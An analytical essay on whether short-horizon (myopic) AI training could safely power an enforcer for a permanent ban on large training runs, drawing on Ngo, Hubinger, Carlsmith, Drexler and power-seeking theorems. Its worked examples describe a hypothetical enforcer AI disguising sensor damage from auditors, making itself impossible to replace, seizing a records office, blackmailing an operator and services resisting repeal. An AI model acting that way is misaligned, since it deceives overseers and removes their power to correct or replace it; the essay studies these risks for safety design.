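In *Arguments Against Myopic Training* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that myopic training, which he defined as rewarding only the next step, makes an agent much harder to train without making it clearly safer.

Scoring by approval is harder because the overseer can't learn from results. When an agent sends an email, an overseer using ordinary rewards can give it 0 points and wait to see the reply. An overseer using approval has to judge the email straight away. Training AlphaGo this way would have required overseers to understand the merits of each move before training it to play them. Ngo thought this would have delayed the program by years or decades.

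Ngo also doubted the gain in safety, because one can convert any approval function into a reward function with the same best actions. If M(s, a) is the approval for action a in state s, the reward is

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ maxₐ′ M(s′, a′)

In the sensor example, the overseer's approval is 8 for upkeep and 1.9 for neglect. The formula gives 8 − 0.9 × 8 = 0.8 for upkeep and 1.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 1 for neglect, which are the yearly rewards the example began with. An overseer who bases approval on expected consequences therefore creates the same incentives as rewarding those consequences. Ngo's example was an agent that collects berries. If gaining power leads to more berries, an overseer who approves of whatever leads to more berries will approve of gaining power.

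Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, accepted the conversion and agreed that short-sighted training need not produce an agent that thinks in a short-sighted way. But he held that small errors in a reward can encourage catastrophic behaviour, whereas small errors in approval are unlikely to. He gave the example of an AI that learned to drive a racing boat in circles because its reward function gave it points for doing so. A person judging each action would not have approved. Similarly, an overseer who saw the berry collector trying to take over the world would disapprove, and the collector would stop.

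A simple calculation supports Shah. Suppose a flaw in the scoring gives the enforcer an extra 0.1 points for each year a certain satellite is out of action. A long-range optimiser with a discount factor of 0.9 would value knocking out the satellite at 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 point, and one with a factor of 0.99 would value it at 10 points. If an overseer scores an action 0.1 points too high, a short-sighted enforcer gains only that 0.1 points. The overseer would also have to review an attack on a satellite and fail to object.

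Ngo answered this too, arguing that a small mistake in the process of producing approval can affect many judgements. An overseer that calculates approval by adding up the flawed scores it expects in future years will also value the attack at 1 or 10 points. And an overseer alert enough to notice the attack and disapprove could equally well punish it under ordinary rewards.

Ngo illustrated the danger of manipulation with an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time. To judge whether a paragraph will help make the novel a bestseller, the overseer has to imagine the rest of the book. If the planned book contains clever propaganda for AI, an overseer who predicts it in detail may fall for it and approve of the first paragraph. An overseer who can't predict the book that well is safe from the propaganda, but Ngo thought they would probably also be unable to supervise demanding work, such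 as making rocket parts months before assembly.

Shah and Ngo largely agreed on what they disagreed about. Shah thought that people can often judge an action without estimating its consequences, by following habits and rules. He also expected the overseer to be more capable than the agent, with help from methods such as *debate*, in which AI systems argue before a judge. Ngo expected that a competitive agent would need approval based on consequences, and that an overseer might as well look at the actual consequences.

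The MONA experiments give both Shah and Ngo some support. The overseer in the programming task made the mistake of ignoring how much the tests covered. The agent exploited this when training credited later results to earlier steps, but not when training was myopic, as Shah's view predicts. Hacking returned under simulated outcomes, which fits Ngo's warning about approval that depends on consequences. But the programming task had only two steps and needed very little foresight from the overseer, so it can't settle whether people could foresee enough to supervise a large project.

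One of Ngo's objections is much weaker for a permanent ban. He accepted that plans lasting years or decades need predictions anyway, because waiting for the results would take too long. The overseer of a ban can't wait fifty years to reward what actually happens, so it has to rely on forecasts. Ngo's point about manipulation still applies, and is probably more serious for an enforcer than for a novelist, because an enforcer supplies much of the information that the forecast depends on.

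### What each rule would lead the enforcer to do

An enforcer scored only on the year's record would neglect its sensors and also have an incentive to delay inspections. If it suspected that a December inspection would reveal a violation it should have prevented, it would score better by postponing the inspection until January. It would have no incentive to deceive anyone about the ban's future, because that wouldn't affect its score.

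Crediting later results gives the enforcer a reason to maintain its network, but also a reason to interfere with how people measure those results. The scores in the table are based on the assumption that the overseer finds out about violations that a dead network misses. If the overseer relies on the network's own alarms, a dead network makes every year look free of violations, so the enforcer earns 1 point each year. Neglect is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 points, more than the 8 from upkeep. The enforcer can hide violations just by letting the network break, whereas the agent in the toy world had to block the camera.

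A forecast can also fail because the enforcer hides damage from the auditors. Suppose the enforcer can make a worn network look sound until after the yearly review, for instance by replacing only the sensors that auditors usually visit, and that doing so lowers its score by 0.1 points. If it neglects the network and disguises the damage, it earns 0.9 points for the year and a forecast worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, for a total of 8.1. Honest upkeep earns 8. A long-range optimiser scored on true results would get only 1.8 points from the same trick, so it would not use it. The short-sighted enforcer is more dangerous here because its score doesn't depend on what actually happens after the review.

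Audits can easily remove this temptation while the network is still sound. If auditors who detect the disguise score the network as worn, a 2% chance of detection is enough to make honest upkeep the better choice. But an enforcer that inherits a worn network has little to lose by disguising it. Honesty earns it 1 point, for one last year of catching violators, while an undetected disguise earns 8.1. Without further penalties, auditors would need to catch the disguise more than 98.6% of the time to deter it. The incentive to deceive is therefore strongest when the ban is failing and the coalition most needs to know. A fine for deception greatly lowers the detection rate needed. If auditors have an even chance of catching the disguise, a fine of slightly more than 7 points is enough to deter it.

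The overseer can also use evidence that the enforcer has no part in producing. For example, the coalition could secretly set up small chip clusters each year and count how many the enforcer found. This would test the network's present condition better than any report. It would reveal less about the future, since a worn network catches as many violators as a sound one. To assess the network's future condition, the overseer would need its own engineers to inspect randomly chosen sensors.

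Even an honest and accurate forecast can reward the enforcer for making itself hard to replace. Suppose the forecasters give the ban a 90% chance of lasting another ten years if the present enforcer stays, and a 70% chance if the coalition replaces it. If they think replacement has a probability of 30%, their overall forecast is

0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 70% = 84%

The enforcer raises the forecast to 90% by making itself impossible to replace. It might store the chip register in a form that only it can use, or let the human inspectors who could take over lose their skills. The forecasters are right to raise their estimate, because the ban does become more likely to last. But the coalition also wants to be able to change its mind about the enforcer, and the score doesn't account for that.

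One remedy is to ask the forecasters how long the ban would last if the coalition replaced the enforcer at the end of the period. The forecast then starts at 70%, and the enforcer can raise it by keeping records that others can read and by training its successors, but gains nothing by entrenching itself. This resembles the safest kind of approval on Farquhar and colleagues' list, in which the overseer asks how well people could finish the job themselves. But the coalition would rarely learn whether these forecasts were right, because it would not replace the enforcer every year. The enforcer would also get no credit for long-term work that only it could continue.

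The overseer could also disapprove of entrenchment, as Shah's argument suggests. This should work for conspicuous acts, such as locking the inspectors out of the register, but less well for a long series of small conveniences that each save money and seem harmless. However, MONA training would give the enforcer no incentive to plan the series as a whole.

Farquhar and colleagues also mention that an agent might take a single action that commits its future selves to a course. An enforcer could do this by signing a twenty-year contract that gives it sole control of the equipment that switches off chips. For MONA, they recommend steps small enough that no single one can do unacceptable harm, and a year is far too long for a system with this much power. With one-day steps, the overseer could examine the contract before the enforcer signed it. But the overseer would then have to judge 365 small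 actions a year by their effect on a ban meant to be permanent, and for most of them any forecast would be little more than a guess.

All these remedies depend on the enforcer caring about its score. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers AIs that want something close to reward but not identical to it, such as being deployed, whatever reward they get. An enforcer that wanted to be deployed would try to make itself hard to replace under all three scoring rules, and would do useful work on the ban's future only while that helped it keep the job.

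## Whether a short-sighted agent can do far-sighted work

A one-year enforcer will prepare for the next decade if its overseer puts the right value on the situation it leaves behind. Someone who holds premise 2, that only an agent that values the long run will do a long-horizon task reliably, may object that the overseer is then doing the far-sighted part of the work. AI researchers argued about this in 2021, and much of their disagreement was about whether an agent can reason about the distant future without caring about it.

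### The dispute over myopic solvers

In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, alignment researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2021) set out a plan for making powerful AI safe with ordinary machine learning. The first step is to describe a kind of agent that can do everything people want from advanced AI but never has a reason to deceive them. His best guess was an agent that is myopic in a stricter sense than the one used so far. It cares only about which action it takes next, and not about what that action causes, even an hour later.

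Such an agent can still be useful if its objective compares its action with a good standard. Hubinger's example is HCH, an imaginary organisation in which a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies in turn. Nobody could run HCH in practice, but an AI could try to give the answer HCH would give. For a ban, the standard might be an ideal inspectorate of honest experts with unlimited time, which would order a new sensor network years before the old one wore out. To match it, the enforcer has to look just as far ahead and order the network too, even though its objective doesn't depend on whether the sensors work afterwards.

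Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, replied under Hubinger's post that this first step was like belling the cat, and that the rest of the plan was uninteresting until someone had done it. He asked which "pivotal act" the AI would perform, his term for an act that stops others from building an AI that destroys the world, which is also the purpose of the ban. They discussed the example of designing molecular machines that have planned effects over hours and days. Yudkowsky held that this work is far-sighted even if its parts don't look far-sighted, just as a computer can plan although its transistors contain no model of the future.

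The commenter TekhneMakre read this as a conservation law, meaning that if an AI's plans succeed in bringing about specific distant results, the AI must have reasoned about distant results. Many short-sighted reasoners might produce such plans together, but a far-sighted reasoner would then be running on them. Yudkowsky endorsed this reading. Hubinger also accepted the law but said it missed his proposal, which involved a single agent. TurnTrout later gave a reason to believe the law. For example, if either of two roads to a shop may be closed, a plan that always reaches the shop must depend on which one is closed. A plan to stop all dangerous AI would meet a great many such obstacles, so whatever carries it out must take them into account.

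The user johnswentworth divided Yudkowsky's position into two claims: that a good pivotal act probably requires long time horizons, and that a myopic solver can't solve a problem that requires them. Hubinger accepted the first claim and denied the second. johnswentworth guessed Yudkowsky would respond that the far-sighted part was now inside HCH, making HCH either dangerous or, more realistically, too weak. Hubinger thought that HCH was safe but probably too weak, and that designers would need a more powerful objective that was still only about the agent's next action.

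Another commenter, dxu, arguing as they imagined Yudkowsky would, compared the scheme to a perpetual-motion machine whose extra gears hide the impossible step. dxu argued that an AI imitating a far-sighted process either leaves out the part that does the useful work or copies the whole process, including its dangers. If the process would deceive people, so would the imitator. Hubinger agreed with the last point and concluded that designers should choose a process that wouldn't deceive anyone. They would imitate this process instead of running it because running it would take too many resources.

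### Reasoning about the future and valuing it

The conservation law is about reasoning and premise 2 is about valuing, so someone can consistently accept the law and reject the premise. A chess commentator, for example, can work out Black's best plan for the next ten moves while hoping that White wins. To get from the law to the premise, Yudkowsky's side needs the further claim that an agent that reasons well about the distant future will come to have aims for it.

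TekhneMakre made that claim about what happens by default, and Hubinger agreed "by default but not by necessity". Richard Ngo asked why an AI trained to imitate HCH wouldn't acquire HCH's long-term goals, since it had to plan for the long term anyway. Hubinger conceded that training on imitation alone would most likely produce an agent with the wrong aim. His plan therefore includes tools for checking whether a model is myopic, which developers would start using before the model was capable of deception. He guessed that developing these tools would be the hardest part.

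Hubinger also pointed to a worked-out design for an agent that reasons as if its actions could not influence any other agent. Joe Collman, another commenter, expected this agent to be too broken to be useful. Imitating HCH means simulating people, and the agent would reason badly about any part of its simulation that counted as an agent.

Premise 2 therefore looks too strong as a claim about every possible agent, since nothing in the exchange shows that foresight requires long-term goals. It is much more plausible as a prediction about what ordinary training produces, and Hubinger and his critics held similar views on that.

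They also discussed how faithful an imitation has to be. Edouard Harris restated the proposal with a trustworthy man called Bob, whose brain people could simulate at a million times its normal speed. Yudkowsky answered that faithful copies of Bob would arrive many years too late, and that imperfect ones would kill everyone if people scaled them up to do vast amounts of work. Hubinger agreed that an AI that merely behaved like Bob would be unsafe, and said he wanted one that was trying to match Bob.

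If an enforcer made 1,000 decisions a day and departed from the ideal inspectorate's choice once in 10,000, it would make about 37 wrong decisions a year. Random errors at that rate might do little harm, but a consistent tendency to trust one government's paperwork would be far worse, even if it affected fewer decisions.

### A billion dollars, one step at a time

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a similar case without relying on imitation. It appears in *Scheming AIs*, his 2023 report on whether AIs might fake good behaviour during training to gain power. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. This person asks an AI for a plan, then for new steps as circumstances change. The AI cares only about the reward for its latest suggestion and isn't powerful enough to seize control of the reward.

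If the person can recognise good steps but cannot think of them, the AI's best way to earn reward may be to suggest steps that actually lead to the billion. The AI then thinks hard about the coming year, but only because doing so earns reward today. Carlsmith suggests thinking of the AI as a succession of agents, each concerned with a very short time. This resembles MONA training, in which an overseer also judges single steps by their prospects.

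Carlsmith argues that a task can need long-term optimisation without needing an AI with long-term goals. The billion-dollar AI steers the future, but only in ways that its user recognises as good. If it can talk the user into rewarding plans that won't work, the result is plans that look good but fail, not plans for an AI takeover. This is less reassuring for a ban than for a business, because a detection system that looks good but fails could let someone finish the training run that the ban exists to prevent.

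Carlsmith grants that several worries remain. Some tasks, such as Yudkowsky's example of molecular machines, may be so hard that people can't even check the steps. Developers may also lack enough control over an AI's goals to make it care only about the short term. And a powerful short-sighted agent could fairly easily become a dangerous long-range one. For the enforcer, a program that carries out every suggestion and prompts it for the next might be enough. Carlsmith shares this worry, but adds that being easy to misuse doesn't make a system as dangerous as one that already has long-range goals.

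His remaining worry is that the method may not compete with training AIs on long-term goals. This should matter less to the coalition than to a company, because the coalition has no commercial rivals. But it still has to keep up with violators, who may be using AIs trained on long-term goals.

### Could anyone recognise a good step in a fifty-year ban?

Some enforcement fits Carlsmith's argument well. Finding a hidden cluster among millions of buildings is hard, but inspectors can check a building once the enforcer names it. The overseer can reward the enforcer within days for each correct tip, without knowing how it chose the building.

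A proposal for ten years of research into new detection methods is much harder to judge. In the billion-dollar example, the person can tell from the bank balance at the end of the year whether the steps were any good, and choose better next time. The overseer of a ban gets very little feedback of this kind, because breaches are rare. Violators also respond to whatever the coalition builds, so a step that was good when the overseer approved it may be useless by the time it is finished. Carlsmith was thinking mainly of AI safety research, which he expects people to need worryingly soon. He doesn't claim that anyone could supervise half a century of work like this.

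Enforcing the ban also gets harder over time. Carlsmith notes that some goals are met in more possible futures than others. For example, many more futures leave next year's drinking water unpoisoned than make a particular company a billion dollars. At first, fairly many futures keep a ban on large training runs intact, because a violator needs an expensive cluster and most years would pass without a forbidden run. As the required computation falls, fewer futures do, so the enforcer has to choose its later steps better than its early ones.

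But the overseer doesn't have to be right every time. Suppose the enforcer proposes one long-range investment a year, and the overseer has a 2% chance each year of approving one that would eventually ruin the ban. The chance of fifty years without such a mistake is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If mistakes stay repairable long enough for a second review to catch nine in ten of them, the yearly rate of lasting mistakes falls to 0.2%, and the chance of fifty years without one rises to about 90%. The second review helps this much only if it doesn't repeat the misunderstanding behind the first, so the coalition should give it to different people and let them use newer evidence. An overseer with mediocre foresight could then be good enough if it recognises bad steps while they can still be repaired.

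### Where to keep the long view

If the enforcer doesn't value the ban's future, someone or something else has to supply the long-range aim. A human council is the obvious candidate. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, expects human leaders to keep control of strategic decisions even when AI is far more capable than they are, because speed matters most in tactics, such as missile defence, while quality matters more in strategy. An AI that can make excellent strategic decisions can also offer people excellent options to choose from. Slow planning doesn't prevent a fast response either. The United States developed its nuclear strategy over decades, but the strategy provides for immediate retaliation. The coalition could similarly agree in advance that if tests show a sevenfold fall in the computation needed, the permitted cluster shrinks sevenfold the same day.

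An adviser may have a reason to manipulate the people it advises. Suppose the ban has a 95% chance of lasting ten years if the council adopts the enforcer's plan, and an 80% chance otherwise. If the council is 50% likely to adopt the plan, the ban's overall chance is 87.5%. The enforcer could make adoption 90% likely by exaggerating the danger, which would raise the overall chance to 93.5%. Drexler proposes judging advice by how well it would work if people followed it. The plan then scores 95% whatever the council decides, so the enforcer gains nothing by exaggerating. Drexler warns that competition between AI systems may still favour those whose advice is most appealing.

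Councils also lose interest and change members. A treaty text lasts longer, and its drafters can build some foresight into it. For example, a clause that cuts the permitted cluster to a third of its size every year allows for better algorithms without anyone thinking of them again. But drafters can't settle how the text applies to machines they never imagined.

For such cases, *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, suggests storing an AI that has spent a long time learning what the founders meant, including in many borderline cases. If an unclear case came up in 2070, the institution would start a fresh copy of this AI to judge it, and would follow the ruling. Since the copy has judged no earlier cases, only what it learns for this one can shift its aims.

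A judge that has been inactive for forty years has a lot to learn, though, and learning it might change its values. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes starting several copies, giving them the facts in different orders and treating disagreement as a sign of trouble. One could also explain a well-informed copy's reasoning to a less informed copy and see whether it objects. If the trouble persists, a cautious institution can choose a worse option that is certain not to be catastrophic. Majority votes reduce the risk from random errors. If three judges each have an independent 1% chance of going wrong, a majority goes wrong only about 0.03% of the time. Voting doesn't help with mistakes that all the copies share.

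The AIs that do the daily work could aim to do whatever the judge would recommend. This is close to Hubinger's imitation scheme, except that the coalition has the resources to run the judge and compare its recommendations with what the AIs do. *AGI and Lock-in* also points out that a system meant to prevent the use of certain weapons needn't treat every borderline case as its makers would, as long as it stops all the flagrant ones. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less confident about keeping AIs motivated by the original aims than about storing those aims or defending an institution that is already dominant. The institution they describe also values its own future, so their work supports keeping the long view outside any single long-serving AI more than it supports doing without a long view.

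### Dividing the work into bounded tasks

A stored judge does nothing until it is asked a question, so someone has to ask it every year what the ban will need in ten years, and then turn the answer into tasks. Drexler argues that essentially all practical tasks are, or can be, limited in scope and duration, and he calls AI systems that perform such tasks "services". The forum LessWrong defines an AI service in his sense as one that delivers bounded results, using bounded resources, in bounded time.

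Drexler's simplest example is translation. A translator may need to know a lot about history and chemistry, but its task ends when it has translated the text. He divides engineering design into similarly limited tasks. One component discusses the client's wishes, another turns them into a technical specification, and others generate designs, simulate them and score the results. Human engineers organise their work similarly. The table shows how a coalition might replace its sensor network. The durations in it are invented.

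| Task | Who does it | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast what hardware violators could use in ten years | AI forecasters | 2 weeks |
| Propose networks that would detect it | Several competing AI designers | 1 month |
| Look for ways to evade each design | AI critics | 1 week |
| Choose a design | The council | 1 meeting |
| Build the network | AI systems and human contractors | 36 work orders of 1 month |
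| Hide test clusters and count how many the network finds | Separate testers | 1 month each year |

The project takes more than three years and prepares for a threat ten years away, but no AI has a task longer than a month. Each AI could do its task without caring whether the ban survives. The council provides the reason for starting, and completing the tasks in order produces a working network based on the forecast.

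But a danger that falls between two tasks may go unnoticed. Forecasters assigned to predict hardware progress won't report that smugglers have begun to bribe inspectors. Drexler would make the search for missing tasks a task of its own, along with monitoring and upgrading the other services. Services that develop services need developers too, but he thinks they can develop one another, so that the regress is "loopy, not infinite". Somebody still has to judge whether the search for gaps was thorough, which is hard because a report that omits a gap looks much like a report on a system without one.

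### Is the whole system a long-range agent?

As a whole, this arrangement foresees threats, gets around obstacles and keeps a ban in force for decades. TekhneMakre's point about short-sighted reasoners applies directly, because the coalition seems to have built a far-sighted agent out of short-sighted parts.

Drexler calls the general argument for treating a system of advanced AIs as one agent "extraordinarily weak". Even if every part is rational, the parts needn't pursue a common goal. The designers in the table compete with one another, and the critics succeed by finding faults in their work. The council can also consult rival components separately, which it couldn't do with a single agent. Drexler compares such systems to the world economy, which tends to gather resources and improve its technology although no single mind directs it. He calls these tendencies tropisms, to distinguish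 them from a will.

But Drexler concedes that people could combine services into something that behaves like a single powerful agent. He adds that evolution produced powerful agents from lesser ones, so a powerful agent might also emerge without anyone intending it.

Whether the components would work together against the council depends partly on how the coalition sets them up. Drexler argues that collusion is easy among a few similar systems that deal with one another repeatedly and see what the others do, but hard among many different systems that each make a single decision without seeing most of the others' actions. The overlapping enforcers described earlier uphold a threat of punishment because they are few, serve together for months and know one another's records, and these same conditions make collusion easier. The coalition would do better not to let such a group check its own results.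 In a later essay, Drexler argues for "open agencies" as an alternative to opaque single agents. In an open agency, people guide AI systems that plan and carry out the work.

The comparison with the economy is weaker for a ban, because the economy serves many purposes and the prohibition regime serves one. By Soares's behaviourist standard, a regime that keeps returning to that purpose wants the ban, whatever its components want. Nuclear inspection wants, in much the same sense, to prevent the diversion of plutonium. Carlsmith's view that some ways of steering the future are much less frightening than others seems right here. If the coalition repealed the ban, a single AI that valued the ban would have a reason to resist. In the divided system, the forecasters would get a different question and the builders would get no more orders, but neither would lose anything they cared about.

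Resistance to repeal could still develop even if no service had that goal. Suppose the coalition keeps the services that were in use when the ban was working well and replaces the rest. Over several decades, it would tend to keep those whose work happened to make the ban hard to repeal, because a ban that is hard to repeal lasts longer. Together, the remaining services could act as if they were defending the ban against the people entitled to end it. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a better goal, an institution that is stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as a vote. The coalition could test whether its regime still met that standard by suspending part of the ban every few years and checking that the services involved stopped.

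## Whether a short horizon removes the motive to gain power

Dividing the work among many services avoids depending on one AI's motives, but it is complicated. A simpler option is to use a single short-sighted enforcer, in the hope that it would have no use for power because power takes time to become useful. Suppose training has worked perfectly and the enforcer really is short-sighted. *Power-seeking* means acquiring resources, influence or protection from shutdown because they help with other goals, so an enforcer could seek power without valuing it for its own sake.

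### What control costs and what it brings in

Suppose the enforcer could take over the office that records violations. It would lose 5 points this month through effort and missed inspections, then gain 1 point in every later month because nobody would question its figures. With a monthly discount factor of γ, the later gains are worth γ/(1 − γ), the same sum as for punishment. If γ is 0.9, they are worth 9 points, so the takeover raises the enforcer's total discounted score. If γ is 0.8, they are worth only 4 points, which is less than the 5 it loses.

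How many points the enforcer gives up depends on how capable it is. If a better hacker could do the same by giving up 0.5 points, even a very short horizon would be enough.

| Cost of taking control | Pays if γ is above | Later months needed, without discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.83 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 |

The coalition might look for an intermediate horizon. Punishing a violator, which lost the enforcer 2 points in the earlier example, is worthwhile when γ is above 2/3. With γ at 0.75, the enforcer would punish violators and still leave the records office alone if taking it over meant losing 5 points. But if taking it over means losing less than 2 points, any enforcer patient enough to punish is also patient enough to take over.

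A short episode may also contain many steps. Suppose the enforcer cares equally about every day of a 30-day month and about nothing afterwards, and that it gains 1 point for each day it has control. Taking control on the first day loses it 5 points and gains it 29. Taking control on the 24th, with six days left, still gains it one more point than it loses. An AI that can act every minute can act 43,200 times in that month, so a horizon that seems short to its overseer may leave plenty of time to gain power and use it.

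Delay makes power less attractive to a short-sighted AI. If the gains from the records office started ten months later, they would be worth about 3.1 points at a discount factor of 0.9, less than the 5 points the AI gives up to get them. A short horizon therefore protects well against slow routes to power, such as building factories or cultivating allies, but much less against fast ones, such as breaking into computers.

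### The power-seeking theorems

This calculation assumes a score that control happens to raise. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask how often power would help an agent if its goal could be almost anything. They model the world as a finite set of states, with a reward for each, and study agents that act optimally. The power of a state s is

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

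where V* is the most the agent can get starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being there already, and E averages over possible reward functions. The factor in front stops the figure growing without limit as γ approaches 1. A state thus has high power if an agent there could do well at many different goals.

Turner and colleagues define what "most" goals favour by taking a reward function and shuffling which states get which rewards. An action tends to be optimal if at least as many of the shuffled versions favour it as favour the alternative.

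Suppose an enforcer can switch itself off for good, or stay on for one step and then settle permanently in one of three other states. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. One such reward averages 1/2 and the best of three averages 3/4, so with a discount factor of γ, staying on is the better choice with probability 1/2 + γ/4. That is 75% at γ = 1, 72.5% at 0.9 and 52.5% at 0.1. At γ = 0 only the next state counts, and the enforcer is equally likely to prefer staying on or switching off.

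The theorems depend on the discount factor in a more complicated way.

| Result | Discount factor | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping more options open tends to bring more power and to be optimal | Any from 0 to 1, though it may be a tie at exactly 0 or 1 | One action's options include an exact copy of the other's |
| Agents tend to avoid shutdown | Proved only at 1, where long-run average reward is all that counts | Shutdown is a single state with no way out, and other lasting outcomes are available |
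| An action that brings strictly more power at 1 also does so slightly below 1 | Close enough to 1 | No further condition |
| Agents accumulate resources at the expense of others | Near 1 | Conjecture only |

Turner and colleagues therefore prove their shutdown result for extremely far-sighted agents. Their result about keeping options open also covers short horizons, but it requires a symmetry that real environments seldom have. Even the switch-off example lacks this symmetry, because the enforcer can reach the off state immediately but needs an extra step to reach the other three states.

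Gaining power can also waste time. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) repeats an example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. With random rewards, the first action is optimal only a third of the time, because it is a detour on the way to the outcomes that are usually best. Turner and colleagues warn that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

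Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that power-seeking theorems give little support to the fear that AI will permanently disempower humanity. Money would help him achieve many goals, but he wouldn't necessarily rob a bank to get it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Similarly, an agent that seeks some power, or wants to keep its options open, may be unwilling to disempower humanity to get more. He also finds it odd to model an agent as clever enough to overpower humanity but with a mind no richer than a simple reinforcement learner's.

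He also objects to counting reward functions, because designers don't pick them by shuffling values among outcomes. For example, someone who meets an old lady could help, insult, mug or murder her. If we shuffled the true moral values of these acts, helping would usually not come out best, but we can't infer from this what a moderately decent person will do.

To show how easily the counting goes wrong, Thorstad replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. With enough states in Dreamland, most reward functions favour going there. If defenders of the theorems accept this, designers have an easy way to disable an AI. If they reply that a sensible agent would treat those states as much the same, they give up the kind of counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

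Thorstad's criticism convincingly limits what the theorems show. It is less reassuring to a coalition that has to build an enforcer, because the calculation about the records office doesn't depend on counting. It takes one plausible score and shows that control of the office would raise it. The coalition has also chosen a job in which control over other people's chips is useful by design. But neither the theorems nor the calculation shows how much power the enforcer would want, and taking over a records office would give it far less power than ruling the world.

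### An agent in a sealed room

One design does remove the motive to gain power in the outside world, at least in theory. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a "boxed myopic" agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. The agent acts only to maximise its reward in the current episode. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps get a reward of 0. The agent could persuade the operator to do something outside, but its rewards for the episode would already be final, so power over the outside world is worth nothing to it.

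The design needs both the room and the myopia. If the agent could act on the world during an episode, it might seize control of its rewards before the episode ended. If it cared about later episodes, it could use the operator to gain power between episodes.

The agent also has to believe that outside power is useless. Cohen and colleagues point out that it might believe its reward is the number in the computer's memory, rather than the number the operator typed. It could then try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that would later alter the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the agent can't learn from experience which theory is right.

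Their remedy is to bias the agent against theories that need a lot of memory to make predictions during an episode. A theory in which the outside world stands still until the door opens needs less memory. They prove that with a strong enough bias, the agent will very probably end up planning only with harmless theories. The proof assumes that any harmful theory that predicts accurately needs more memory than the true theory does. They give only informal arguments about how the agent behaves before that point. Nobody could run the algorithm in practice, because it would have to simulate the whole world.

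An enforcer can't have this protection, because it has to act on the outside world and learn the results while its episode is still running. In a month-long episode, for example, it might cut the power to a cluster in the first week, and the overseer would score the outcome in the fourth. Its actions can therefore affect its reward through the outside world. If it takes over the sensors in the first week, it can make every report more favorable for the rest of the month.

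The coalition could put only a planner in the sealed room. Each morning an operator would bring in the latest monitoring data, ask for a list of sites to inspect and score the list before leaving. Inspectors would visit the sites only after the episode had ended, so the operator would have to score the list without knowing what they would find, as in MONA training. People or other AI systems would have to deal with any forbidden run that began while the door was shut.

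Even then, one of the safeguards would be weaker. Cohen and colleagues consider whether the agent might blackmail the operator by threatening to cause damage outside the room unless it gets a high reward. They think this is not extremely dangerous, because the agent can affect the world only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room. But enforcing the ban requires the operator to act, and an operator who carries out a long list of instructions may not know which of them would cause the damage.

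### Short-sighted AIs against far-sighted ones

A short-sighted enforcer may also face violators whose AIs plan much further ahead. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman give a reason to think it could compete with them. They expect most of AI's usefulness to come from systems with short-term goals, such as designing a bridge or writing a program, whose work people can judge on its own merits. To take over, an AI with long-term goals would have to defeat people who had the help of all those systems.

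Barak and Edelman think intelligence brings diminishing returns in long-range strategy. Good weather forecasters beat simple rules of thumb for the next few days, but nobody does much better than the seasonal average for a date months away. In their view, business and politics are similarly chaotic. They point to Swedish army test results, in which chief executives and politicians scored lower than people in some professions with shorter-range problems, such as medicine. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing with a firm run entirely by AI, and don't expect the all-AI firm to have much of an advantage. If they are right, a human council could supply a ban's long-range strategy and leave the rest to short-sighted AI enforcers.

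Critics answered that the test results are weak evidence, because chief executives are still unusually clever and their success also depends on many other things. One pointed out that technology and wealth keep growing over long periods rather than fluctuating randomly, so a long-range plan to acquire them could work. Another commenter, imagining Yudkowsky's reply, suggested that an AI with no advantage in long-range planning would choose a short plan, such as hacking into as many computers as possible.

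Another reply is that training could lengthen a short-term AI's horizon. If people judge an AI by results, they reward it for good work and also for faking the evidence of good work. Suppose the overseer scores the enforcer every month, and auditors discover a year later that it falsified some sensor readings. The natural response is to train it against those cases. It may learn not to falsify readings, or only to avoid falsifying them in ways that auditors would discover within a year. In the second case, the training has given it an aim that reaches a year ahead, although the coalition only wanted a good month's work. Training it against problems discovered after ten years could lengthen its horizon again.

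The same thing can happen without any such training. The commenter who argued this imagined a case where 95% of AIs had short-term goals and tampered when they could, while the other 5% had long-term goals and behaved well for the time being. If each audit catches half the tamperers and the coalition replaces them with copies of the AIs that passed, the share of AIs with long-term goals rises from 5% to about 63% after five audits. The commenter put the chance of a significant tampering problem at perhaps 40% with the training methods of the time, and called this a wild guess.

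Others in the discussion objected that some tampering would be discovered and alarm people, and that a firm would suffer from a dishonest AI much as it does from a dishonest employee. That is a fair point about firms, but the overseer of a ban is in a worse position, because a hidden training run does no visible harm until somebody uses the result. Refusing to train on late discoveries would avoid lengthening the enforcer's horizon, but it would leave the coalition with an enforcer it knew was cheating.

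### A ban on long-range planners

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that an advanced AI built to maximise its reward has a strong incentive to take control away from humans if they might withhold that reward. They extend the argument to "long-term planning agents" in general. They think testing is unlikely to reveal the danger in a sufficiently capable agent, so they want governments to forbid developers from building one and to control the resources needed to do so.

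Such a ban would need an enforcer too. If premise 2 is right and only an agent that values the long run can do long-range work reliably, the law might forbid any AI that could enforce it reliably. The coalition could exempt such an AI, but it would then rely on an agent whose dangers testing can't reveal. It could instead leave the long-range work to people and use AI only for bounded tasks, which is the clearest way to stay within the law.

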